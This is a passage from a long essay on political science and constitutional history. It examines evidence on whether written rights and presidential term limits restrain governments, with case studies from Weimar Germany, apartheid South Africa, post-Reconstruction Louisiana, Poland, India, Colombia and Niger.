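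In *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg (2018) widened the test to nine rights. They measured practice mainly with scores that other researchers had derived from the annual human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. The table gives their main estimates for seven of these rights. A positive number means better practice, and the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is in brackets.

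| Right in the constitution | Link with practice where there is no independent constitutional court | Change in that link where there is one |
|---|---|---|
| To unionize | 0.82 (0.25) | −0.41 (0.94) |
| To form political parties | 0.65 (0.24) | 0.39 (0.71) |
| Freedom of religion | 1.08 (0.42) | 0.96 (0.63) |
| Freedom of expression | 0.24 (0.54) | −1.60 (2.11) |
| Freedom of movement | 0.25 (0.34) | −13.07 (1.09) |
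| Ban on torture | −0.29 (0.16) | 0.48 (0.29) |
| Gender equality | −0.78 (1.05) | −1.76 (3.03) |

As a rule of thumb, an estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. In the middle column, only the estimates for the three organizational rights meet that test. The sizes of these estimates are harder to interpret, because practice on these rights is scored 0, 1 or 2 and the estimates are not points on that scale. If they come from an ordered logit, a common model for such scores, a right to unionize or to form parties roughly doubles the odds of a better score, and freedom of religion roughly triples them. The essay also finds that rights to education and healthcare were not associated with higher spending.

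The null result for free speech is less conclusive than it looks because few countries lacked a free-speech clause to serve as a comparison. By 2010, 97 percent had one. The matched sample for expression has 204 observations (each is one country in one year), against 1,426 for unions. Measurement may also affect the results. Outside monitors can easily see that a government has banned a union, but torture happens in secret, so a decline in it might never appear in their reports.

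The fullest version of the research is a book, Chilton and Versteeg's *How constitutional rights matter* (2020), which adds survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of five countries. Its database covers 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. In a blog post about the method, *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg describe four increasingly demanding comparisons for each of eight rights. For the right to unionize, they went as follows:

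1. Countries with the right treated workers slightly better than countries without it.
2. Countries that added the right did better in the five years afterwards than in the five years before.
3. Over the same years, labour rights declined in countries that made no change, while they improved in the countries that added the right.
4. The improvement remained after the authors allowed for other factors that might affect both the text and the treatment of workers.

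When countries added individual rights to their constitutions, practice hardly changed.

Chilton and Versteeg's explanation also bears on a problem in Weingast's game, which is that each member of a large group would rather stay at home while others confront the ruler. A union can persuade its members that the government has crossed a line and assure each of them that the rest will turn out. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, they argue that this works in autocracies as well as democracies, because many modern autocrats want to appear to follow the constitution. But they reject the comparison with Ulysses and his ropes, and call constitutional rights "speed bumps" that organized groups can use to slow a government down but that will not stop one set on repression.

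On this evidence, a right to a guaranteed income would start at a disadvantage. People receive payments individually and don't need an organization to spend them, so the right would not come with organized groups to defend it.

### Do independent courts help?

Jefferson told Madison that judges would enforce a bill of rights. If they do, the gap in respect for a right between countries that have it in their constitutions and countries that don't should be wider where courts are independent and can strike down laws. Chilton and Versteeg tested this in their 2018 essay. Countries with independent courts do respect rights more in general, but that doesn't show that courts are enforcing the text, because governments that respect rights may also leave judges alone.

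The right-hand column of the table gives the change in that gap, and none of the positive figures passes the rule of thumb. Other statistical models gave a few positive results, for religion, torture and speech, but these disappeared when the researchers changed the method. They concluded that they had no consistent evidence that independent courts strengthen constitutional rights.

That is a weaker conclusion than saying that courts make no difference. For the right to unionize, the standard error is so large that the true change could plausibly lie anywhere between −2.3 and 1.4, so courts might cancel the benefit of the written right or more than double it. For religion and expression, the matched samples contained no country that had an independent court but lacked the right, so they could not be used to test whether the text mattered more where courts were independent. The very large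 negative estimate for movement probably comes from a few unusual countries. The estimates for torture lean towards Jefferson's view, because the ban is associated with worse practice where there is no independent court and slightly better practice where there is one, though the difference could be due to chance.

Earlier studies reviewed in the essay reached different conclusions about whether independent courts make written rights more effective. Frank Cross compared 53 countries and found that independent courts did not improve the enforcement of constitutional bans on unreasonable searches. Charles Crabtree and Michael Nelson found that such courts reduced the effect of some written rights. But James Melton found that rights to free expression, association and movement did affect practice in authoritarian countries with very independent judges, although few such countries exist.

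Chilton and Versteeg offer four reasons why courts might be weak, one of which is retaliation. Russia's first constitutional court ruled on a series of heated political disputes before it had built up public support, and President Boris Yeltsin suspended it in 1993, two years after its creation. Milder methods also work. In 2016, Republican majorities in Arizona and Georgia each added two seats to their state's supreme court, which Democrats objected to as court-packing.

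The second reason is that judges who fear retaliation avoid confrontations. They may decline to hear a political question, delay the effect of a ruling, or interpret a law narrowly instead of striking it down. This caution can do some good. One of the biggest victories for religious groups in Russia came when the Constitutional Court left a restrictive law in place but refused to let officials use it to cancel existing registrations. But a court that protects its authority through such caution will leave many violations uncorrected.

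Third, judges tend to agree with the people in power, who usually appointed them. The political scientist Robert Dahl observed in 1957 that the US Supreme Court never disagreed with the country's lawmaking majorities for long. If that holds elsewhere, courts will protect a majority from a small group more reliably than they protect a minority from the majority, the case that worried Madison.

The last reason is that courts are poorly suited to handling some violations. Torturers rarely rely on a law that a judge could annul, and the government holds most of the evidence. Rights to housing or healthcare raise a different problem, because enforcing them means deciding how to spend public money.

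The authors support these reasons with examples and admit that nobody has a systematic record of attacks on courts. They also suggest that court rulings may need organized supporters. In 2000, South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled for people without housing, but the government never fully carried out the decision. In 2002, the court ruled for patients who needed HIV drugs, and the government did carry out that decision. A large patients' movement, the Treatment Action Campaign, had brought the HIV case and kept pressing the issue afterwards.

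### Longer lists and a wider gap

Constitutions promise more rights than they did in 1946. Of the 87 rights that Chilton and Versteeg count, a country at the 10th percentile had 4 in 1946 and 24 in 2016. At the 90th percentile, the number rose from 38 to 62.

In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) ask whether longer lists of rights have made governments behave better. They count how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contains and compare that number with an overall score for human rights practice, using data on up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018. A move from the 10th to the 90th percentile in number of rights is associated with a score about half a standard deviation lower. They also examine human rights practice after 96 adoptions of a new constitution. Where the new text was in the top quarter for number of rights, practice later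 scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than after the other adoptions.

Their explanation is that rights are supposed to be priorities, and a government cannot prioritise everything. Money runs short and rights conflict, so officials choose which rights to honour, and they can use one as an excuse for violating another. Russia's 1993 constitution has one of the longer lists of rights, and after Vladimir Putin came to power, his government cited religious freedom, human dignity and the protection of children to justify restrictions on free speech and gender equality. Weingast's focal point then becomes less clear, because both sides can claim to be defending the constitution.

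Voters do not seem to expect this drawback. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 Chileans in 2022, shortly before a referendum on a draft constitution with an exceptionally long bill of rights. Most planned to reject the draft, as the country then did, but still thought that more rights were better.

These comparisons do not prove that long lists of rights cause bad practice. Countries often write new constitutions after a war or the fall of a regime, and people who expect abuse may ask for more protection. Comparing only new constitutions removes some of this problem, but not all. The Russian case is also hard to interpret, since a government with so much control over parliament and television might have restricted speech just as easily under a shorter list. Some countries manage long lists reasonably well. Courts in Germany and elsewhere make the government show that a restriction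 serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than necessary, which makes it harder to use one right as a pretext for violating another.

Other research looks at who made the constitution. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) covers constitutions that democracies adopted between 1900 and 2015. It reports gains for democracy where rival political forces had agreed on the text, especially in the early years, while the balance of power among them still held. Public involvement in the drafting seems to matter less, perhaps because citizens who attended a drafting meeting, unlike rivals who share power, may have no way to punish a breach. Bologna Pavlik and Young, in *Public Participation and Constitutional Compliance*, found little evidence that public involvement improves compliance overall, though it did improve compliance with provisions on property rights and the rule of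 law.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

A term limit is much clearer than most rights, because anyone can tell when a president has stayed past it. It also restricts the most powerful person in the country on a known date. These features make it a good test of whether a written rule can restrain someone with a strong reason to break it.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), looked for every case since 2000 in which a president had reached a term limit. They found 234 in 106 countries up to August 2018, counting leaders twice if they extended the limit and later reached the new one. For each country, they read news reports and scholarly work to find out whether the president had tried to stay in office, how, and with what result.

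Some cases required judgement. President Frederick Chiluba of Zambia let his supporters campaign, sometimes violently, for a third term, then abandoned the plan a day before the bill to allow it was due in parliament. The study counted this as a failed attempt, but did not count Donald Trump's jokes about staying in office.

They found 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. The table sorts these by the main method.

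| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

One study reports that about a third of the presidents who reached their term limit tried to stay in office, but its count of 60 attempts out of 234 is 26 percent. Outside the strongest democracies, it puts the share at about half. Of the 60 attempts, 46 came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections rather than through coups.

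None of them openly ignored the constitution. An earlier study listed nine leaders who did so between 1870 and 1993. The contrast depends partly on classification, because a president who postpones an election indefinitely and cites unrest is not obviously following the rules. But even leaders who ignore other parts of the constitution take care to change term limits formally. China's government routinely violates the constitution's free-speech clause and has never amended it. When Xi Jinping wanted the option of a third term as president, the legislature first removed the term limit, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favour.

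All 16 presidents who tried to abolish term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for one extra term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because of how strong the presidents were rather than what they proposed, since only a very strong president would try to abolish term limits.

Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 met unexpected public resistance. In Paraguay, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both houses and the help of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. The Senate passed the amendment in 2017. Opposition parties, journalists' associations and the Catholic Church objected. About 3,000 people protested in the capital, and some burned the Senate's part of the Congress building. One protester died. Cartes gave up his plan in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción, and Congress then voted the amendment down.

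Courts did much less. Only Colombia's court stopped an attempt, though Niger's also tried. In 12 of the 40 successful attempts (30 percent), courts helped the president by reinterpreting the limit or approving another way around it. Many countries in the sample lacked independent judges, so this finding does not show what independent courts could do.

McKie's *Comparative Continuismo* reached a similar result with a different sample, 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who had reached the end of their terms since countries there adopted or restored term limits in recent decades. Thirty percent tried to get around the limit. A later version of the study, summarised in the blog post *Abolishing Term Limits* (2019), covers 221 presidents and finds the same share.

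The two research teams disagree about why attempts fail. Versteeg and colleagues stress miscalculation. People under an authoritarian government hide their opinions, so a president can overestimate his support until a small protest suddenly grows. McKie finds that elections had been more competitive where attempts failed than where they succeeded, but less competitive than where presidents never tried. On this evidence, the failures were close calls rather than gross mistakes. Both could be right about Paraguay, where Cartes had the votes in Congress but faced opponents who could mobilise. If McKie is right, though, the strength of the opposition before an attempt explains its failure better than the protests do.

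Baturo's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits* covers leaders in all kinds of regimes since 1960. It finds that whether they tried to stay in office also depended on what they would lose by leaving, including income, status and immunity from prosecution. In the earlier compliance condition, these losses increase G, the gain from a breach, so the ruler complies only if the chance of removal is also higher.

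*Legalistic autocrats* (2025) uses a new dataset to compare amendment procedures in which two chambers vote jointly with those in which they vote separately. This difference could decide whether an amendment passes. Suppose an amendment needs a two-thirds majority, and the president's party holds 85 of 100 seats in the lower house and 20 of 50 in the upper house. The party has 105 of 150 votes in a joint sitting, five more than it needs, but in separate votes it falls 14 short in the upper house.

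The two counts of presidents stop before 2020, so they miss later cases such as Russia's amendment of that year, which let Putin run again.

### Does the text cause the restraint?

Governments do not adopt rights at random, so all of these comparisons risk confusing the effect of a rule with the effect of whatever led people to write it. For example, Tunisia's main union federation was one of four organizations that brokered the compromise behind the country's 2014 constitution. If unions there now have more freedom, the cause may be the written right or the strength that helped them shape the constitution. Matching countries by their other rights does not solve this problem, because two countries with similar constitutions can have unions that differ greatly in power. Timing does not solve it either, because a democratic transition can produce a new constitution and better treatment of workers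 in the same year.

The same problem could hide a benefit. Countries with a ban on torture scored slightly worse than similar countries without one, at least where courts were not independent. This is probably because countries with a history of torture are more likely to forbid it, rather than because the ban made the police more violent. If so, the comparison is biased against the ban, and the average could hide a modest improvement. A finding of no measurable effect is therefore compatible with some effect, although a large and general one would be difficult to miss across so many countries and years.

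Term-limit studies have a different problem, which is that counting attempts to stay in office misses the presidents whom the limit deterred. About three quarters of the presidents in the larger dataset left on time without trying to stay, and nobody can observe how many would have stayed if there had been no limit. Some were tired or unpopular. Others may have wanted another term but judged that they could not get it, in which case the limit worked.

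The way presidents tried to get around term limits is better evidence that the text has some force. Forty of them sought an amendment, which they would not have done if the limits had meant nothing. Seeking an amendment gave them legal cover, and most of them got what they wanted. But it also forced them to announce their plans and hold a vote, so opponents knew when and where to gather. In Paraguay, protesters stopped Cartes, and they knew when to act because he needed Congress to change the rule.

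## How have determined executives defeated entrenched rights?

Paraguay's president gave up once opponents had gathered against the amendment he needed. Governments in Germany, South Africa, the American South and Poland also faced written limits but got past them, using different methods. Better drafting would have obstructed some of these methods far more than others.

### Germany's Enabling Act

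Article 76 of Germany's Weimar constitution, adopted in 1919, allowed amendments on any subject. Two thirds of the members of the Reichstag, the elected house, had to be present, and two thirds of those present had to agree. The Reichsrat, which represented the states, also had to approve by a two-thirds majority.

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. After an arson attack on the Reichstag building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president suspend seven basic rights in an emergency. The decree suspended all seven, including personal liberty, free speech and freedom of assembly. Police and Nazi storm troopers then jailed thousands of Communists without trial. The decree also let the national government take over the powers of the states, and by mid-March the government had put Nazis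 or their allies in charge of every state they did not already control.

Under Article 48 the Reichstag could have demanded an end to these measures. But Hindenburg had dissolved it on 1 February, and in the election of 5 March the Nazis won 288 of the 647 seats and their nationalist partners 52. That gave the government 340 votes, enough to pass ordinary laws but fewer than the 432 it would have needed to amend the constitution with every member present.

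The cabinet proposed the Enabling Act, which would let it make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag voted on 23 March in an opera house, with storm troopers inside the building. All 81 Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were also absent, many for the same reasons. The government feared that a boycott would leave too few members for a valid vote, so its supporters first changed the house rules to count deputies absent without an excuse as present. The 94 Social Democrats present voted against the Act. Everyone else there voted for it, and it passed by 444 to 94.

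The two Catholic parties could have stopped the Act even then. With 538 deputies voting, it needed 359 votes. The Centre Party cast 72 of the votes in favour and its Bavarian sister party cast 19. If both had voted no, the Act would have had 353 votes, six too few. If all the elected deputies had been free to attend, the Centre could have blocked it alone.

The Centre's leader, Ludwig Kaas, told its deputies that the government would get its way by other means if they rejected the Enabling Act. Hitler had promised him to respect the churches, the states and the independence of judges, and Kaas expected a letter confirming this, but it never came. Many deputies also feared for their safety. Some objected in private but voted with the party. The Reichsrat approved the Act the same evening by 66 votes to none, because the Nazis now controlled the state governments that instructed its members.

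The Enabling Act contained limits of its own, which the Centre could point to as safeguards. They did not last long.

| Limit in the Enabling Act | What the government did |
|---|---|
| The Reichstag and the Reichsrat must remain as institutions | banned every party but its own in July 1933; abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934 |
| The president's powers must remain intact | merged the presidency with Hitler's office in August 1934 |
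| The Act lapses if another government replaces the present one | carried on when the leader of its nationalist partners resigned in June 1933 |

The government had some legal cover for the changes of 1934, because in January the Reichstag had passed a law allowing the cabinet to make new constitutional law. By then, however, the ban on parties had removed every opponent from the Reichstag.

Until he died in August 1934, President Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler, and the army would probably have obeyed the president. But Hindenburg had wanted an authoritarian government, and the generals wanted to rearm. The judges accepted the Enabling Act as valid. The trade unions might have called a general strike, but storm troopers occupied their offices on 2 May 1933 and arrested their leaders.

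### The Cape franchise

South Africa's constitution at the time was a British statute of 1909. In the Cape Province, men of any race could vote if they met property and literacy tests. Under section 35, nobody there could lose the vote because of race unless both houses of Parliament, sitting together, passed a bill with the support of two thirds of all their members. Section 152 protected both section 35 and itself in the same way, which ruled out a two-step repeal like Hungary's.

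This protection had already failed the Cape's Black voters in 1936, when Parliament easily reached the two-thirds majority and removed them from the common voters' roll. Voters of mixed ancestry, officially called Coloured, stayed on it.

The National Party came to power in 1948 on a programme of apartheid (racial separation). In 1951 it passed a law moving Coloured voters to a separate roll, from which they would elect four white members of Parliament. The two houses sat separately, and each passed the law by a simple majority. The party's lawyers argued that Parliament had been free to choose its own procedure since 1931, when Britain gave up the power to legislate for South Africa, and a 1937 judgment supported them.

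Four Coloured voters, one of them named Harris, challenged the law. On 20 March 1952 the five judges of the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously declared it void. Chief Justice Albert Centlivres accepted that Parliament was sovereign, but held that on this subject "Parliament" meant the two houses sitting together and passing a bill by a two-thirds majority. The two houses sitting apart had therefore not made a law.

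The government responded with an act that turned Parliament into a court with power to overrule the Appellate Division on the validity of laws. The new High Court of Parliament met in August, without the opposition, and reversed the March judgment. In November the Appellate Division struck down this act too, in the second Harris judgment. The Appellate Division held that the new body was Parliament under another name, not a real court that could protect citizens' rights.

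Prime Minister D. F. Malan gave way, and Coloured citizens voted on the common roll in the 1953 election. The National Party won with more seats than before. Malan then tried to remove Coloured voters from the common roll through joint sittings, the procedure section 35 required, but could not get a two-thirds majority.

His successor, J. G. Strijdom, changed the bodies that stood in the way. One ordinary law of 1955 required 11 judges to hear any case about the validity of an act of Parliament, which let the government appoint several new judges. Another enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and ended proportional representation, so that the majority party in a province could take all of that province's elected seats. The National Party then had 77 senators and 94 members of the lower house. That made 171 of Parliament's 248 members, five more than it needed for two thirds. A joint sitting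 passed the change in February 1956.

The enlarged court upheld this by ten votes to one in November 1956. The constitution let Parliament decide the Senate's composition by ordinary law, and section 35 required only two thirds of whatever members the houses had. Oliver Schreiner dissented, arguing that a Senate created to produce a two-thirds majority was not a real house of Parliament for this purpose. Even Centlivres, the chief justice from the Harris cases, voted with the majority, so the government had probably not needed to pack the court as well.

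White voters could have stopped the plan by voting the government out. Tens of thousands of war veterans had marched against the 1951 law, and a women's group that became known as the Black Sash held silent vigils against the Senate law. But Coloured voters numbered only about 50,000 in an electorate of well over a million, and most white voters did not care enough about Coloured voters' rights to change sides. The National Party gained nine seats in 1958, and Parliament later abolished the four separate seats for Coloured voters.

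### The Fifteenth Amendment in Louisiana

Southern state governments defeated the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting without changing its text. The amendment lets Congress enforce the ban by law, and Congress did so for a few years after 1870.

Louisiana shows how that enforcement weakened. In April 1873, after a disputed election, a white paramilitary force attacked Black men holding the courthouse at Colfax and killed at least 62 of them, many after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors convicted three of the attackers. In 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions, partly because prosecutors had not clearly alleged a racial motive. Federal troops stopped protecting the state's Republican government the next year.

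Black Louisianans nevertheless kept registering in large numbers for two decades. In 1898 white Democrats wrote a new state constitution that required voters to pass a literacy test or own property. It favored white voters without mentioning race, by exempting men who could vote on 1 January 1867, before Black men in the state could do so, and their sons and grandsons.

| Year | Black voters registered in Louisiana |
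|---|---|
| 1896 | 130,334 |
| 1900 | 5,320 |
| 1904 | 1,342 |
| 1910 | 730 |
| 1964 | about 165,000 |
| 1967 | about 303,000 |

Congress could have intervened to protect Black voters in the South. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of federal elections, but several western Republicans, who cared more about silver coinage, helped Democrats shelve it in the Senate. Democrats later won control of both houses and the presidency, and in 1894 they repealed most of the older enforcement laws. By then many Northern voters had lost interest, and Southern Democrats gained seats in Congress from Black disenfranchisement.

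The Supreme Court also declined to act. Jackson Giles, a Black man from Montgomery, Alabama, asked the federal courts to put him and thousands of others on the voters' roll. In 1903 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that if white Alabamians were conspiring to keep Black citizens from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them." Holmes thought only the state's people or the political branches of the national government could give relief. He was using Madison's argument about parchment barriers as a reason for a court not to enforce the text.

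Later judges did more to protect voting rights. The Court struck down exemptions like Louisiana's in 1915, though the state then let officials test whether applicants "understood" the constitution. In 1944 it ruled against whites-only primary elections. Most of the recovery in Louisiana's figures before 1964 came after that ruling.

The largest increase followed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed after state troopers in Alabama beat civil rights marchers on television. The act suspended literacy tests in most of the South, sent federal officials to register voters where local officials refused, and required states with a bad record to get federal approval for new voting rules. In Louisiana, the share of Black adults registered rose from 32 to 59 percent within about two years. The amendment's text had not changed in 95 years, and Congress passed the act using the enforcement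 power it already contained.

### Poland's disputed judges

Hungary's Fidesz party could rewrite the constitution because it had two thirds of the seats. Law and Justice, the right-wing party that won Poland's election in October 2015, held 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, the Sejm. Amending the constitution required 307, so the party had to work around the existing text. Under that constitution, the Sejm elects the 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal for nine-year terms. The Tribunal's rulings are final and must be published immediately.

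The outgoing majority had given Law and Justice an opening by electing five judges before the election, although only three seats would fall vacant before the new Sejm met. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them in the early hours of 3 December 2015. Later that day the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had lawfully filled three of the seats, but Duda never swore in the judges it had elected to them. Schultz and Krzyżanowska (2026) write in *Halloween at the Constitutional Tribunal* that his refusal turned a constitutional duty into a presidential privilege.

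Law and Justice then passed an ordinary law that required 13 judges for most important cases, a two-thirds vote to strike down a law, and hearings in the order cases arrived. New laws might have waited years for review. The Tribunal struck down these rules in March 2016, and Prime Minister Beata Szydło's government refused to publish the ruling. Under the constitution, rulings normally take effect on publication, so the government could claim that this one had no force.

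The Tribunal's president kept the three disputed judges from hearing cases until his term ended that December. Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges the new Sejm had elected, took over after a contested vote and let them sit. Schultz and Krzyżanowska describe the Tribunal that followed as a "government enabler".

Duda could have prevented this by swearing in three judges. The Tribunal could rule against the government but could not publish its rulings in the official journal. Large crowds protested, but Law and Justice kept its majority and won again in 2019. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights, but only if all the other governments first agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values, and Hungary promised to veto any such finding against Poland.

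The Tribunal has proved harder to repair than to capture. Donald Tusk's coalition, which took office in December 2023, argued that the disputed judges and their successors tainted the whole court, and refused to publish its rulings, as Szydło's government had done in 2016. The coalition also left vacancies open until March 2026, according to Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026). Tusk had hoped for a friendlier president after Duda, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, won the 2025 election.

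The EU's Court of Justice has supported the coalition's view, finding that the Tribunal is no longer an independent and impartial tribunal established by law (Jaraczewski and Pech, 2026, *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*). But the Venice Commission, an advisory body of constitutional lawyers, criticised the refusal to publish the Tribunal's rulings.

By September 2026 the Sejm had elected eight new judges. Nawrocki received the oaths of three and refused those of the other five, using the veto that Duda had in effect invented. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls receiving the oath a largely ceremonial act. The five judges Nawrocki refused took their oaths in the Sejm instead, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, did not recognise them.

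On 30 October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month and took charge as the judge with the longest career. Police kept Święczkowski out of the building. Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal, turned his plane around and entered the Tribunal shortly after midnight.

The eight new judges met on 3 November. A general assembly needs two thirds of the judges, which is normally 10 of 15. Szczerbiak (2026) explains in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* that the new judges' supporters left out the two suspended leaders and the last of the disputed judges, which reduced the total to 12 and the quorum to eight. This reasoning is circular for anyone who doubts that the five oaths were valid, because a judge who took one of those oaths had ordered the suspensions.

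There was little agreement over the next few weeks. On 18 November, three chambers of the Supreme Court resolved that the Tribunal's rulings are valid even if they are not published, according to Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026). This weakens the tactic of withholding publication, which both governments had used. But the government has a reason to ignore the resolution, because one of the chambers consists of judges whose own appointments the European Court of Human Rights has found irregular.

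Meanwhile, ordinary people have lost a remedy. Korwin-Piotrowska said in November that the Tribunal had decided no citizens' complaints in 2026 and blamed Święczkowski, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026). On 4 December, Euronews' *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* (2026) reported a plan to reform the Tribunal and clear 1,200 cases. The Tribunal had new judges, but still no leadership that both the president and the government accepted.

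### What better drafting could have changed

The table sets out the method in each case and some wording that might have blocked it.

| Case | Method | Wording that might have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | amendment under coercion | no amendment may transfer parliament's lawmaking power to the cabinet |
| South Africa | packing | changing the Senate's composition takes the same two-thirds vote |
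| American South | non-enforcement | no state may use literacy tests, property tests or poll taxes |
| Poland | capture by ordinary law | judges take office when elected, and rulings take effect when announced |

Better wording would have helped most in South Africa. The National Party wanted its actions to be lawful, and it obeyed two judgments that it hated. If section 152 had also protected the Senate's composition, Strijdom's plan would have needed the two-thirds majority he lacked, and the judges would probably have said so. Coloured citizens might then have kept the vote for another decade, but perhaps not much longer, because by 1966 the National Party held about three quarters of the lower house and could probably have reached two thirds without packing the Senate.

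Clearer rules would have closed some gaps in Poland. The oath that Duda refused to receive comes from an ordinary law, and the constitution could have let judges take office without it. But the duty to publish rulings was already clear, and two governments with opposing politics ignored it. Law and Justice could also have taken over the Tribunal lawfully by waiting, since an ordinary majority in the Sejm elects the judges. By 2023 it had chosen all 15. Requiring a two-thirds majority to elect judges, as Germany does, would have prevented that, but at the risk of deadlock.

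In February 1869 the Senate approved a version of the Fifteenth Amendment that also barred discrimination based on property or education, but Congress dropped that ban from the final text, partly because some Northern states had such tests themselves. The broader version would have made Louisiana's 1898 rules plainly illegal and given later judges less room to uphold similar ones. It would not have stopped the killings and ballot fraud, which were already illegal, or made Congress and the Court of 1903 more willing to act.

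Wording would have mattered least in Germany. In 1933 the cabinet was already jailing deputies, and within 17 months it had broken clear limits in its own Enabling Act. Article 79(3) closed the gap in Article 76 after the war. Before 1933, some lawyers had argued that Article 76 contained an unwritten limit, much like India's later basic structure doctrine. Carl Schmitt, the best known of them, made that argument in 1928, but in 1933 he joined the Nazi Party and praised the Enabling Act as the provisional constitution of a new Germany.

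## When did entrenched limits hold, and who upheld them?

In 1933 the deputies, the president and the generals who could have stopped Hitler all let him continue. Written limits have survived elsewhere because people in similar positions refused to cooperate, sometimes at the last moment, and some of them lost their careers for it.

### India's Emergency

On 12 June 1975 Judge Jagmohanlal Sinha of the Allahabad High Court ruled that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law in her 1971 campaign, mainly by using government staff. He cancelled her election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her stay on as prime minister while she appealed. On the night of 25 June, at her request and before the cabinet had met, the president declared an emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance". Police arrested opposition leaders before dawn.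 Over the next 21 months the government detained more than 100,000 people, many of them without trial.

With many of its opposition members in jail, Parliament passed the 39th Amendment in two days that August. The amendment took disputes over a prime minister's election away from the courts and declared Gandhi's own election valid. It came into force the day before the Supreme Court was due to hear her appeal. In November the Court used its basic structure doctrine to strike down the clause that protected her. It still ruled that she had won her seat lawfully, because Parliament had also rewritten the election law and applied the changes retroactively to the 1971 election. The judges thus defended their power to review amendments but left the prime minister in office. Days later Chief Justice Ray, whom Gandhi had promoted after his dissent in 1973, assembled 13 judges to reconsider the doctrine.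 He dissolved the panel after two days of argument.

The Court gave way completely on detention. Nine high courts had held that prisoners could still ask a judge whether their detention was lawful. In April 1976, in ADM Jabalpur, the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one. Madison had told Jefferson that habeas corpus laws would fail in an emergency, and in India the Supreme Court accepted their suspension. Justice H. R. Khanna, the only dissenter, had asked the government's lawyer whether there would be any remedy if a policeman killed a man out of personal spite. The lawyer answered that there would be none while the Emergency lasted. The following January the government passed Khanna over for chief justice in favour of a judge from the majority, and he resigned.

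The 42nd Amendment, of December 1976, barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments and lengthened parliament's term from five years to six. Gandhi could therefore have delayed an election further, but she called one for March 1977 and released most of the opposition's leaders. Historians still argue about her reasons, which may have included foreign criticism, a wish for legitimacy and reports that she would win. Her Congress party fell from 352 seats to 154, and she lost her own seat to Raj Narain, who had brought the original case against her. She resigned, and the army did not intervene.

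Congress still controlled the upper house, so the new government needed its votes to undo her amendments and could reverse only part of them. The 44th Amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, required the cabinet to request an emergency in writing, and stopped governments from suspending the right to life. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on reviewing amendments.

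Voters did more than judges to end the Emergency, but they could do so only because Indira Gandhi called an election. If she had expected to lose, she might have delayed it, and the constitution as she had amended it would have allowed the delay.

### Two courts and two presidents

Colombia's 1991 constitution limited presidents to one term. Congress amended it in 2004 so that Álvaro Uribe could run for a second, and the Constitutional Court accepted the change. His supporters then sought a referendum on allowing a third term, but the Court blocked it on 26 February 2010. According to Versteeg and colleagues, the judges found procedural defects by seven votes to two. They also held, by five to four, that a third term would change the constitution so much as to replace it, which only a constituent assembly could do. Some polls had put Uribe's approval at 90 percent, but he accepted the ruling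 and left office that August.

Niger's President Mamadou Tandja reached the end of his second and last term in 2009. He proposed a referendum to give him three more years, during which he would introduce a constitution without term limits. The Constitutional Court advised in May that this was unlawful, because the constitution made the term limit unamendable. Tandja dissolved parliament the same month. In June the Court repeated its view in a binding judgment, so he assumed emergency powers, disbanded the Court and appointed new judges. The constitution required parliament's approval for the emergency powers, but he had already dissolved it. He held the referendum in August. The opposition boycotted it, and officials reported that 90 percent had voted yes.

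Clearer wording cannot explain the difference. Niger's constitution expressly barred amendments to the term limit, while Colombia's judges had to infer a limit on amendments and did so by a one-vote majority.

The two presidents' powers differed more. A Colombian president could not dissolve Congress or dismiss the Constitutional Court. To run again, Uribe would have needed election officials to defy the Court and put him on the ballot, with the vote only three months away. Tandja could lawfully dissolve parliament, the body best placed to object, and he did so before he moved against the judges. Uribe also had more reason than Tandja to obey his country's court, because he owed his second term to its 2005 ruling in his favour.

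Uribe also had less to lose by leaving, since his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, was ready to run and won the election. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tandja's party had a possible successor too. Uribe may simply have believed that a president should obey a court. Nobody can tell how much that belief mattered without knowing what would have happened if he had refused.

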